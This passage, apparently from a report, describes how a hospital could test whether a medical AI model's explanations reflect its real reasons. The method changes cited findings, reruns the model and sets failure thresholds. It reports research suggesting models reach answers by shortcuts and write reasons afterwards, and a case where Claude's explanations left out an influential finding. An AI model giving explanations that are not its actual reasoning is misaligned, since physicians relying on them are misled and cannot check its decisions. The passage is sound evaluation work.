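Software runs the faithfulness test without a physician, by changing the patient's record and running the model again. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tried a simple version on six fairly small or older models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts (21.2%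 when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong).

Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and generate the reasons afterwards. But in an easy case, several clinical findings point to the same diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used them all. Their result that cited concepts mattered more on harder questions fits both explanations.

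Another problem is that a model's answer can change by chance. In their worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, the model changed its answer after the researchers removed "DiGeorge syndrome", which the published summary of the case doesn't mention. It also changed its answer when they only reworded the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such tests unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. Models can answer the same question differently each time, react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, or ignore the input and rely on background knowledge.

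A more careful test can reduce these problems, though not eliminate them. The hospital's researchers replace a finding with a normal value instead of deleting it, and run the model 20 times before and after:

*effect of a finding = (share of runs with the original diagnosis before the change) − (share after it)*

Say the model diagnoses heart failure in all 20 runs, and the explanation cites a high level of BNP, a blood marker of heart failure. When the researchers change the BNP to a normal level, the model gives the same diagnosis in 9 of 20 runs, so the effect is 0.55. They also reword the record without changing its meaning, to see how large an effect can arise by chance. Finally, they change all the cited findings at once, in case changing any one alone leaves the diagnosis the same.

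They also test the findings that the explanation leaves out. In one medical question in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had little effect on its answer, and never mentioned the patient's mental status, which had a relatively large effect. A test limited to the cited findings would have missed that omission. With 15 findings per record, the whole test takes about 36,000 runs of the model, plus the rewordings and joint changes. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) takes a similar approach, splitting each explanation into single claims and checking them by intervention.

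The test itself also needs checking, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes how. Researchers edit a model so that they know which of two explanations is faithful, then count how often a test scores that one higher.

### What would count as failure

The hospital registers its thresholds in advance. They are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably set them elsewhere.

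| Part of the study | Result that counts as failure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Control explanations | For correctness, the model's own explanations of right diagnoses score less than one point above the shuffled or opposite ones | The ratings carry no weight |
| Planted errors | Raters find fewer than half | A lack of reported errors means little |
| Decisions | No clear rise in the share of wrong diagnoses that physicians reject | The hospital can't claim that explanations help catch errors |
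| Faithfulness | In over a quarter of cases, changing all the cited findings has no more effect than rewording, or an unmentioned finding has a larger effect than any cited one | The hospital can't present the explanations as the model's reasons |

If the ratings fail the checks that use controls or planted errors, the ratings are unreliable, but the explanations may still be good. The decision experiment could also miss a small benefit, so finding none would leave the claim unsupported but wouldn't disprove it.

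The faithfulness test should come first because it takes almost none of the physicians' time, while the other parts take about 104 hours at five minutes per decision and four per rating. Stumpf and colleagues also want researchers to check fidelity, their word for faithfulness, before any study with users. If the explanations fail the test, the hospital can skip the other parts or test a more modest claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating such texts as arguments for a person to weigh, and the decision experiment can still show whether they are useful in that role. Physicians who use them would have to know that the texts do not give the model's reasons.
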